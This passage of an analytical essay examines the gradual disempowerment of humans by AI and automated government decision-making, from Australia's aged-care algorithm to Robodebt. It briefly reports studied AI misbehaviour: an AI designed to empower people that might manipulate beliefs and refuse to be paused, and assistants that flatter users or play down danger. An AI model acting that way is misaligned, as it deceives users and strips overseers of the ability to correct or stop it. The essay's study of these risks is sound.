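Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether the elite would lose control too. Everyone else fares much the same in both accounts, and if human dominance requires many people to share control, the outcome Davidson considers more likely, in which a small group ends up in charge, is also a loss. The disagreement does affect the remedy. If a small group ends up in charge, the remedy is to limit that group's power, which it will resist. But if the powerful would also lose control, they have a selfish reason to help prevent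 it.

### Would people notice in time?

A slow process gives people time to react. Davidson thinks truthful AI advisers could warn presidents and company heads that they were about to lose control, and that there are few enough of these leaders that they could probably agree on a way out. He finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies would let it happen to them.

A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. This would help a lot with revocability, but only whoever controls the AI can use it. Some people think corrigibility would be enough. In the LessWrong discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem it would solve. But if a ministry's corrigible software stops a citizen's benefits, the ministry can correct it, and the citizen is no better off unless she can make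 the ministry act.

Duvenaud doubts that governments would let ordinary people have AI advisers powerful enough to organise a successful protest. He expects governments to keep the best models for themselves. He also thinks people can see a disaster coming and still fail to agree on how to stop it, as they have with world wars.

Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. People gain an edge over one another by using AI that isn't quite aligned with human interests, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. Truthful AI is on sale the whole time, but the few people who still want the truth and invest carefully are a shrinking minority.

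There is some evidence of such a preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting a user's picture of reality, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. These were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, where some users seem to have sent, word for word, messages the chatbot had written for them. The risk rose over the period studied, and users rated the riskier conversations more highly.

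That finding is about individuals, many of them perhaps in distress, and a high rating for a flattering answer is weak evidence of a political preference for being misled. *Who's in Charge?* does suggest how one could lead to the other. Before people compete with independent AI, they will compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects the users' values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people care about, even though a person did all of it.

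### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the thesis on sociological grounds. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people in these accounts hardly react to their own decline, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. He lists the social mechanisms through which they respond.

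Some of these mechanisms would slow AI down. People who feel they are being denied a freedom often try to get it back, which psychologists call reactance. Workers who blame AI for layoffs can form movements even if AI didn't cause the layoffs. Other mechanisms would make countries diverge. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States regulates lightly, so Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He even imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals".

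His "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to change how the technology develops. This could happen before any such AI exists, and might prevent it from being built.

Jedlička is right that the scenario is too smooth, but his examples of resistance are less reassuring than he suggests. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he admits that the direct impact was often short-lived. His best modern case is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won limits on the studios' use of AI. The strike worked because the studios needed scripts and only writers could supply them. It would have achieved nothing if the studios had already replaced the writers. This leverage is the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

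So a lot depends on timing. Resistance is strongest while people are still needed, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose the chance to resist. As *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises it, institutions delegate more to AI because people are inefficient, people's own abilities then waste away, and resistance becomes increasingly impossible. Nobody has shown how fast this social mechanism would run compared with the backlash that Jedlička expects.

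Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain it. Their argument therefore depends heavily on who controls force. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that suppressed unrest might leave the existing order stronger.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the thesis's assumption that institutions start out serving people fairly well and able to correct themselves. If they were never that good, everything built on the assumption needs to be re-examined. This objection seems fair, though it may not make the future any better, since a government that already ignores poor citizens has less responsiveness to lose. It matters most for measurement, because we can only detect a decline if we have an accurate account of the starting point.

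### Attempts to measure human influence

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking the number, size and membership of minimal decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left.

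People could lose control gradually, as a five-person planning board might if a single program inherited the vote of each member who retired. The board decides by majority, so at first any three people can carry a decision, and there are ten possible groups of three. After one retirement, only four all-human groups of three are possible. After two, the three remaining people must all agree to carry a decision without the program, while the program needs only one of them to vote with it. After the third, the program holds three votes and the two remaining people can't outvote it, even though each step replaced only one person.

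The last position matches the end state Moon and Boudreaux describe, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would produce the same pattern, so we have to identify who belongs to the coalition as well as count how many coalitions there are.

People could lose control through fewer human seats, more machine votes, or agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. For example, five human board members could keep every vote, so a count of votes would show no loss of control, yet they could choose only among three sites that a program had shortlisted.

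*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a person who acts on an AI's advice, and compares several ways to measure that person's power. One existing measure, POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. The paper objects that the result depends on which goals the researcher assumes to be likely. POWER also fails to separate control from luck, since a person who receives a fortune whatever she does would score very highly while controlling nothing. Another measure, empowerment, is how much a person's actions can change what happens next. This captures control, but someone might have many ways to change the world and none that gets her what she wants.

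*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the ability to attain many different goals, and explores an AI designed to increase total power across all people. The paper lists possible side effects, including that the AI might manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to let people pause it. If it refused, people would be unable to revoke its control, even though it was designed to increase their power. The measure also leaves out people's ability to influence one another, which is a large part of politics.

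Other projects are closer to ordinary statistics. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI, including its builders and the people it affects. That could show power concentrating among AI companies, but not whether voters still influence their government. Duvenaud told Wiblin about plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing over time.

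### What would count as evidence that it has begun?

Figures on AI use alone can't show whether people are losing control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost any power that matters, and many would say they had gained some. It suggests combining such figures with interviews and other studies of the people who use AI in a given job.

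Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way to restore their influence. Evidence that the process has begun should therefore show that people's influence is falling and becoming harder to restore.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the staff and knowledge for it. Public agencies can test this. A benefits office, for example, could switch off its software for a week each year and count how many claims its staff can decide. If the number fell every year while the office kept reporting that humans were in charge, that would be good evidence that human control was becoming nominal.

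Several predictions also follow from the tax loop. In countries where AI companies pay a growing share of tax, public spending should respond less and less to what voters want, and the decline should be steeper than in similar countries that still tax mainly wages. Strikes should stop winning concessions in the most automated industries. A government elected on a promise to take some function back from machines should find that it can't, or that it isn't willing to accept the consequences.

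A clear failure of that last prediction would be the best evidence against the thesis. If a heavily automated country voted to bring people back into its courts or tax office against the wishes of the companies that ran the software, and then did so, that would show that voters can still change policy when the economy no longer depends on their labor. As of December 2026, no country has automated enough of its work to test this well. There is some early evidence from chatbot users, but it concerns private life much more than power.

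## Do machines already make the decisions, and does that defeat the demand?

A simpler objection to the demand that people stay in charge of decisions is that they aren't in charge now. Software scores loan applications before any banker sees them, ranks job candidates, balances the electricity supply from second to second and writes first drafts of policies that ministers will announce. A person usually signs off on the decision, but often they have only agreed with the software. If so, people can't keep the upper hand, because they have already lost it.

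Roman Yampolskiy's claim that people have already surrendered much of their control rests partly on the number and speed of automated tasks, and partly on the difficulty of judging machines' decisions. He told Conn that relying on machines is fine as long as they make good decisions, meaning the ones people would make with enough intelligence, data and time. But working out where a machine's decisions diverge from those is, he said, "exactly the unsolved Value Alignment Problem". If people can't tell when a machine has decided badly, a right to intervene is of little use to them.

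In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) rejected the claim that machines never really decide anything because people use them to decide. He distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people are able to make a US president's decisions, but only the president has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

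Joshua Greene's remarks in Conn's article suggest a better reply, although he wasn't answering Yampolskiy. He wondered what decision an AI system could make that no human had in some sense delegated to it. He thought people don't mind machines making decisions, but want to choose which ones. By this standard, a bank that deliberately automates its small loans hasn't surrendered anything.

But people can deliberately give away something they can't get back, and the people who choose to delegate are often not the ones who live with the results. So we also need to ask what someone who disagrees with a machine's decision can do about it.

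### Four steps from advice to command

Machines can have four degrees of power over a decision:

1. **The machine informs.** It supplies facts or a draft, and a person works out what to do.
2. **The machine recommends.** It picks or ranks options, and a person can realistically choose a different one.
3. **The machine decides, subject to reversal.** Its output takes effect unless somebody changes it, and somebody can.
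4. **The machine decides with no practical way back.** Nobody handling the case can change the result in time, or at a cost they can bear.

Albania's "AI minister" has so far mostly informed people, though it sounds like an example of the most extreme step. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted Diella, a digital assistant on the government's online portal, to the cabinet and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". A month later DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported no evidence that Diella had a true decision-making role. It was still giving portal visitors simple answers, and a presidential decree had made Rama responsible for it.

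Opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. They lost in October 2026, partly because there was legally no minister whose appointment the judges could review. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court said using AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

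Diella may soon do more. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which presents the government's new procurement system, Rama says Diella will assemble each bidder's paperwork from more than 40 public registers. It will also oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency adds that decision-making will remain human. That may be true, but if officials routinely approve whichever bid the software recommends, their control will be only nominal.

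A navigation app suggests a route, which the driver can ignore. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sends banks a score that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. This score is also formally a recommendation, since a bank may lend to someone with a poor one, but in practice it is close to a decision. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a German court found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low.

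Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue an assessment without any official looking at it. Taxpayers can ask on their return for a person to review it, and anyone who disagrees with the result has a month to object. The software makes the decision itself, but people can still reverse it without undue burden.

### An algorithm that assessors can't overrule

Australia has gone further. Since November 2025, its Support at Home programme has paid for older people's care at home. As Liao explains on the website Aged Care Guide, a trained assessor visits or calls and enters details of the person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a level of funding, which the assessor can't change even if they judge it clinically wrong.

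People still formally make the decisions. According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates decide each person's level using methods that the rules prescribe. For home care, that method is the algorithm. Human control usually becomes nominal because people are busy or too trusting, but here the legal design makes it nominal.

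Under early guidance, assessors were to have an override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove it came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Independent senator David Pocock asked the department's representatives what the point of the assessors was.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes an October 2026 report on the tool by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and that the public couldn't tell from the available information how an assessor's answers produced a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations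 to claim welfare debts that many people didn't owe.

The department has an escalation process for complex cases, and a review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. The government has also changed how people can correct errors in assessments, though HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) argues that the change is inadequate. But as of December 2026, if the assessor has entered everything correctly and thinks the algorithm's result is wrong, neither the assessor nor the older person has a practical way to get it changed.

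### Have people surrendered control?

The counterargument that people lost control long ago treats all these cases alike, counting every automated output as lost control. But a chatbot that answers questions takes no power from anyone, and German taxpayers can still get a person to change their bill. Only the Australian case looks like people giving up control, and even there it isn't obvious that they gave up anything to a machine.

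Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it applies rules that people wrote. Moor gave an example of how easily a computer gets the credit for a human decision. A company announces that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only worked out which 20% of the staff had the least seniority. Similarly, in Australia the assessors lost power, mostly to the officials who chose the rules and removed the override.

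It also matters whether people want to reverse one decision or take back the whole role. An assessor can do neither, but Parliament can do both. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. If Parliament passes such a law, the assessors, who still know how to assess people, will have their power back. So the role is revocable and humans keep preponderance over it. That won't console someone waiting for care, who can't contest the power over her whether a machine or a ministry holds it.

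The same distinction helps with Yampolskiy's point about speed. Nobody can approve each adjustment that software makes to an electricity grid, but engineers can set limits beforehand, study what went wrong afterwards and change the settings. This works well only if mistakes are small or repairable. With some decisions, a single mistake could be a catastrophe, so speed is a good reason to keep those decisions away from machines altogether.

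His point about noticing when machines diverge from us is harder to answer. In Australia the problem came to light partly because assessors had met the older people and could compare the result with what they had seen. Their experience let them recognise a bad answer without a general solution to value alignment. But assessors who have spent ten years typing answers into a form may be much worse at this, and their successors may never have decided a case at all. By the time the law restores the override, the people able to use it could be gone.

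These examples don't defeat the demand for human dominance. If people have given up control that they could take back, that is a reason to consider taking it back. The counterargument would succeed only if they couldn't take it back, which none of the examples shows.

### Moor's test

Which decisions should stay with people is a separate question. Moor thought that much of the answer depends on evidence, because reasoning alone can't show whether a computer is good at a particular kind of decision. He proposed two ways to find out.

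When a decision has clear standards, we can judge the decision maker by its record. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. When the standards are fuzzy, as with a professor's grades, people disagree about which answers are correct, so the reasons matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommended treatments acceptable.

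The second kind of evidence is less reliable now. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had used. A modern language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any answer, but the justification may not describe how the model reached that answer. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that traditional ways of checking a system also seem to fail when the system is vastly smarter than the people checking it. Track records therefore matter more than they did in 1979, but a meaningful one is hard to get for decisions that lack clear standards.

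Moor also rejected three rules that many people would find sensible. One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He replied that saving many lives through computer diagnosis could outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding for ourselves. Another was that computers should never make decisions that people make better. He thought some work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it would be worth slightly worse decisions.

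The last was that computers should never make decisions that people can't override, which sounds like a demand for human dominance. Moor imagined computers that drive much more safely than people do, and accidents that rise sharply when passengers override them. It would then be better to prevent passengers from overriding them.

This is a convincing argument against giving everybody an override on every decision, but not against letting society change its mind about the cars. A country could lock the controls during a journey and still ban the cars next year if the accident figures got worse. Human dominance requires only that society keep the power to make changes like that ban.

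The department could defend its aged-care tool in the same way, by arguing that assessors' overrides would make the results worse. But Moor would ask for the evidence. The department told the Ombudsman about 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had tested older versions of the tool, under laws that have since changed. The Ombudsman didn't check whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. The tool may be better than the assessors, but nobody has shown that it is, so the department has a poor basis for forbidding them to overrule it.

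Moor's one firm limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which take priority. We judge every other decision by whether it serves those goals, so if a computer changed them, we would have nothing left to judge the change by. He thought this rule would still leave computers a very wide range of decisions.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) defend a similar limit in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. Their scale distinguishes systems that achieve objectives people set, systems that adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. They oppose the third kind without responsible human oversight. This limit is hard to apply because a machine with a broad goal has to choose smaller ones along the way. Government software designed to cut hospital waiting times, for example, might favour patients who are quick to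 treat, in effect setting a priority between patients that no minister chose.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought competence was the wrong test of whether computers should make a decision. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how seriously people took it. In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some might even be "correct". But he held that people ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

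Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer may know a lot about infections without ever having had one. This answers the claim that a machine can't understand human affairs well enough to decide them. But Weizenbaum had already conceded that the machine might be right, so he can't have been worried only about wrong answers.

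On a stronger reading of Weizenbaum, a defendant may be owed a decision from somebody who knows roughly what it is to be afraid, to miss one's children and to lose years of one's life, as a human judge does. No track record could show that a machine meets that requirement. But if a machine's decisions kept fewer innocent people in prison, anyone who agreed with Weizenbaum would have to explain to the additional innocent prisoners why they should serve time for the sake of having a human judge. His list also includes psychiatrists, but he gave no test for whether teachers or loan officers belong on it.

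### Facts, values and the rationing of care

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) offers such a test, which separates questions of fact from questions of judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so if an AI reads the scan better than a doctor, people should use the AI. The choice of immigration policy has no single right answer and depends on what a society values, so people should make it. He suggests that once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back.

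Some of his readers weren't convinced. One thought that even if there were good evidence that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, a society might still reasonably refuse to accept the deaths they cause. Another wrote that people's answers to moral questions depend on whether they have had lunch. Once a society has decided how to combine everyone's values, this reader added, there may well be a best answer, which AI could help to find. A machine could probably do the combining, but somebody has to choose the method, and different methods favour different people.

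Rationed care is a harder test, because the same decision involves both facts and values. Suppose two women of 88 both need help to shower. One lives with a healthy husband who helps her, and the other lives with a husband who has dementia and needs her care. How much help each woman gets at home is a question of fact, but whether the state should pay less for a woman because her husband is willing to do the work is a very contentious question of values. Yet on the assessor's form, that question might appear as a box labelled "support available at home", with a number of points attached.

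Schneier's distinction therefore divides the decision into two parts. People can settle the values in advance by setting the points, and an algorithm can then add them up. This approach has considerable merit. The department argues that money for care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. Without them, an older person's care might depend on how generous her assessor was.

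But nobody can foresee every case. Whoever set the points may never have imagined an 88-year-old woman caring for a husband with dementia, so she gets a result that no person considered for someone like her. This is why Schneier's suggestion that machines send hard cases back to people matters so much, and the Australian system mostly lacks that step.

How wide the exception should be is another question of values. The Ombudsman recommended that officials be able to substitute their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The second condition is broad, since more care would be in almost anyone's interests, and officials who applied it generously would soon exceed the budget. A narrower rule might let assessors change a result if they give written reasons, and require the department to publish how often they do so. The published figures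 would also provide the evidence Moor asked for, because a high rate of overrides in one type of case would suggest a fault in the points.

### The European right to a human decision

European law protects people from some automated decisions, whether the decisions concern facts or values. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example is a website that rejects a loan application without human review.

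Article 22 allows three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if she explicitly consents. In both cases it must let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The third exception is for automated decisions authorised by EU or national law. That law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include human intervention. Germany's automated tax assessments fall under this exception and give taxpayers a way to reach an official, but a less careful parliament might authorise something closer to Australia's tool. The right is therefore weakest against governments, whose decisions are often the hardest to escape.

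The word "solely" creates another gap, because an organisation could add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have said that token review isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, a standard that an Australian assessor would not meet.

The Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in the SCHUFA case. The credit agency argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected applicant could have had nobody to complain to, since the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency didn't refuse the loan. But the ruling leaves room to argue about what counts as drawing strongly. A bank that departs from the score in one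 case out of 20 could say that its staff really do make the decisions.

The EU's separate AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. It mostly requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their output, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will. DW overstates the Act when it writes that a human must review and sign off every algorithm that influences public administration.

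Some governments have moved towards looser rules. Britain kept the European right when it left the EU, but in 2025 it passed a law that lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people and offer human review afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that firms could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

Even when fully applied, Article 22 protects individuals only from decisions about them. A woman who is refused a loan can invoke it if she knows that software made the decision. But if software shortlists the sites for a new power station or drafts a national budget, the result may affect millions of people without being a decision about any one of them, so nobody can invoke the right.

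## What is lost when machines enforce the law?

Enforcing a law takes four steps: detecting a breach, identifying the person responsible, deciding whether to act, and imposing the penalty.

Machines have done much of the work of detecting offences for decades. The first American speed cameras were installed in Arizona in 1987, and CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention*, a road-safety guide from the US public health agency, counted 171 communities using them in January 2022. San Francisco began using 33 cameras in March 2025. A car can be traced to its owner by its number plate. Identifying a pedestrian used to take a witness, but software can now compare faces with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces this way in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. The force's software only raises an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person.

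In the most automated systems, nobody decides whether to penalize a particular person. Some Czech roads have cameras that measure each car's average speed over a stretch of road and trigger a ticket whenever that speed exceeds a threshold that a person chose. A machine can also send the fine, whereas imprisoning someone still requires police, judges and guards.

Software also helps write the police reports behind more serious cases. Elizabeth Joh (2019) noted in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* that Axon, the largest seller of police body cameras, wanted to generate reports directly from the recordings. Axon has sold software that does this since 2024, and since January 2026 California has required police to disclose when AI helped to write a report. An officer still signs the report, but prosecutors and judges rely on it. Even if there is a human at every later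 step, they may all be working from a machine's account of what happened.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Speed limits look like the easiest laws to automate, since a driver is either over the limit or not. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue mock tickets based on a car's speed record from a commute of about an hour and the speed limits on its route. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks.

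One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent, a contrast that Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) also describes. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

All the programs processed the same drive, but Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that their results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, which would have meant more than 500 tickets in an hour. Hartzog and colleagues later pointed out that there were never more than two police cars on that route, and often none.

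The programmers disagreed mostly about questions the law had never needed to settle. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a car spends a minute slightly over the limit, has the driver committed one offence or 60? Should a longer stretch of speeding count as a worse offence? Even with its cruise control set to the limit, the Prius went over it on hills, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was trying to obey.

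Small differences between programs are more worrying than the extreme figure of 500 tickets, because a town would notice 500 tickets and fix the program within a day. A program that issued four tickets where another issued two would look normal, and its programmer would have doubled the penalty without any legislator voting on it.

Adding lawyers may not help as much as hoped. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that would advise the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is. The participants didn't recognise their errors. They were students working to a short deadline, though Escher and colleagues think many real projects have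 similar conditions. Outside the experiment, Colorado's software asked applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a word that appears nowhere in the rules.

### Should enforcement stay inefficient?

Hartzog and colleagues argue that governments should deliberately keep some of the inefficiency of human enforcement. Legislators have generally assumed that enforcing a law would take officers' time and that most minor breaches would go unpunished. Suppose a driver speeds 200 times a year and gets a $100 fine once every two years, an average of $50 a year. If a camera catches her every time, she owes $20,000 a year, so the law is in effect a different one even though its wording and the fine haven't changed.

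They therefore propose that anyone who automates one part of enforcement should keep people involved in another. If cameras detect violations, people should review what the cameras flag. If software also works out who is guilty, a person should check its conclusion, and if it issues the penalty, a person should hear appeals.

People who enforce the law can deal with cases that programmers didn't foresee. A driver may have been speeding to get a passenger to hospital, which American courts can excuse as necessity. A robotic car may slide through a stop sign on snow but record that it stopped, because its wheels weren't turning.

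But this defence of inefficiency combines discretion with luck. Discretion spares the driver who was going to the hospital because she had a good reason, while a shortage of police spares anyone who didn't happen to pass a police car, which is hard to defend as a principle of justice. If the law is too strict to enforce fully, legislators could change it, as Alain Kornhauser, a transport researcher at Princeton, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*. Everyone knows that a driver can do nine miles per hour over a limit of 55, he says, so "why isn't it written that way" with a limit of 64?

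California has done more or less what he suggests. Under its law for the new speed cameras, fines start at $50 for driving 11 miles per hour over the limit. This seems better than relying on a shortage of police, because every driver gets the same tolerance and can find out what it is. It doesn't solve the hospital case, which still requires a person who can cancel the fine.

Hartzog and colleagues also worry that perfect enforcement would make justified lawbreaking impossible. They mention Martin Luther King and Gandhi, who are odd examples because both broke laws openly and expected to go to jail. The argument better fits people who broke unjust laws in secret, such as those who hid fugitive slaves, or gay couples who lived together when their relationships were crimes. Machines that detected every breach would have stopped them, and may have kept the laws in force for longer because nobody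 could have seen that the forbidden conduct was harmless. This is a serious objection to universal surveillance, but it barely applies to speed cameras.

### Machines that don't care who is driving

Human discretion is also often unfair. *Location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), a paper in *Science*, used data from the ride-hailing company Lyft to compare drivers in Florida. It found no discernible difference in how white and minority drivers sped. But at the same speed, police were 33% more likely to ticket minority drivers, and those drivers' fines were 34% higher. This is unusually good evidence of bias because Lyft recorded the speeds, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what officers wrote down.

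Officers often write down a lower speed as a favour. Nearly a third of Florida's speeding citations are for exactly nine miles per hour over the limit. Other factors also influence how officers treat drivers. *The value of remorse* found that drivers who reported apologising to the officer had received lower fines. In more than 134,000 drunk-driving arrests in Washington State, officers treated drivers more harshly on the driver's birthday.

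None of this affects a speed camera, which can also change behaviour without heavy punishment. In the Czech system, the average car broke the limit on 30% of its trips before a ticket and 20% afterwards. Christian Traxler, who co-wrote the study, says in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* that a fine of 70 euros worked no better than one of 35. Drivers evidently responded to learning that the cameras would catch them. A government that automates enforcement could therefore cut its fines a lot without losing much deterrence, and lower fines would also solve most of the $20,000 problem.

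Consistency is a much weaker argument for machines when software predicts crime instead of measuring it. Van Brakel's *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe* describes programs that tell police which streets to patrol or which children might become offenders. Police record more crime in districts they patrol heavily, so the software may keep sending them back whatever the true crime rate. The predictions can also be very inaccurate. Journalists checked 23,631 predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Police in Kent, Karlsruhe and Stuttgart have abandoned such software.

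### A government of laws

Better predictions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* (2018), Emily Berman sees three obstacles to officials relying on machine-learning models, even models that are right 99% of the time. People often can't understand how a model reached its result. The models find correlations instead of causes, so their mistakes fall on people more or less arbitrarily. They also contain programmers' value judgments, which nobody can see from the output.

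She concludes that officials should use such predictions where the law gives them wide discretion and mistakes do little harm, and avoid them where the law leaves them little discretion. A police chief who can send patrols anywhere can reasonably consult a model, but an officer needs legal grounds to arrest somebody, and a high score from a model that nobody can explain is a poor substitute for those grounds.

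A program that applies a tight rule step by step can follow it faithfully, whereas a model that predicts the answer replaces the rule with an estimate. Berman would keep predictive models away from tight rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who seem to disagree. They hold a view, common among people who turn legislation into software, that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that a provision that calls for judgment needs a human. But they have step-by-step programs in mind. In the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government replaced a rule with an estimate far cruder than anything Berman discusses.

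### How Robodebt worked

Australian law reduced a person's welfare payments based on her earnings each fortnight. The government suspected that many people had under-reported their earnings, but the tax office's records mostly showed yearly totals. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency's software spread a person's yearly pay evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the software calculated a debt, and she had to prove that she didn't owe it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

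Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and counts her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000, and the government demands that she repay benefits she was entitled to. This was likely to happen to anyone with irregular work, which is common among people on benefits.

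Officials had compared these records before, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and investigated about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week.

The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and that about 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The government refunded the money, dropped the remaining claims and paid A$112 million under a settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

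Few of the people responsible faced serious consequences. A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging wouldn't be lawful without new legislation. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, rejected her findings against him and stayed in parliament until 2024. A public service inquiry found that 12 officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct, but it couldn't punish those who had already left. The anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

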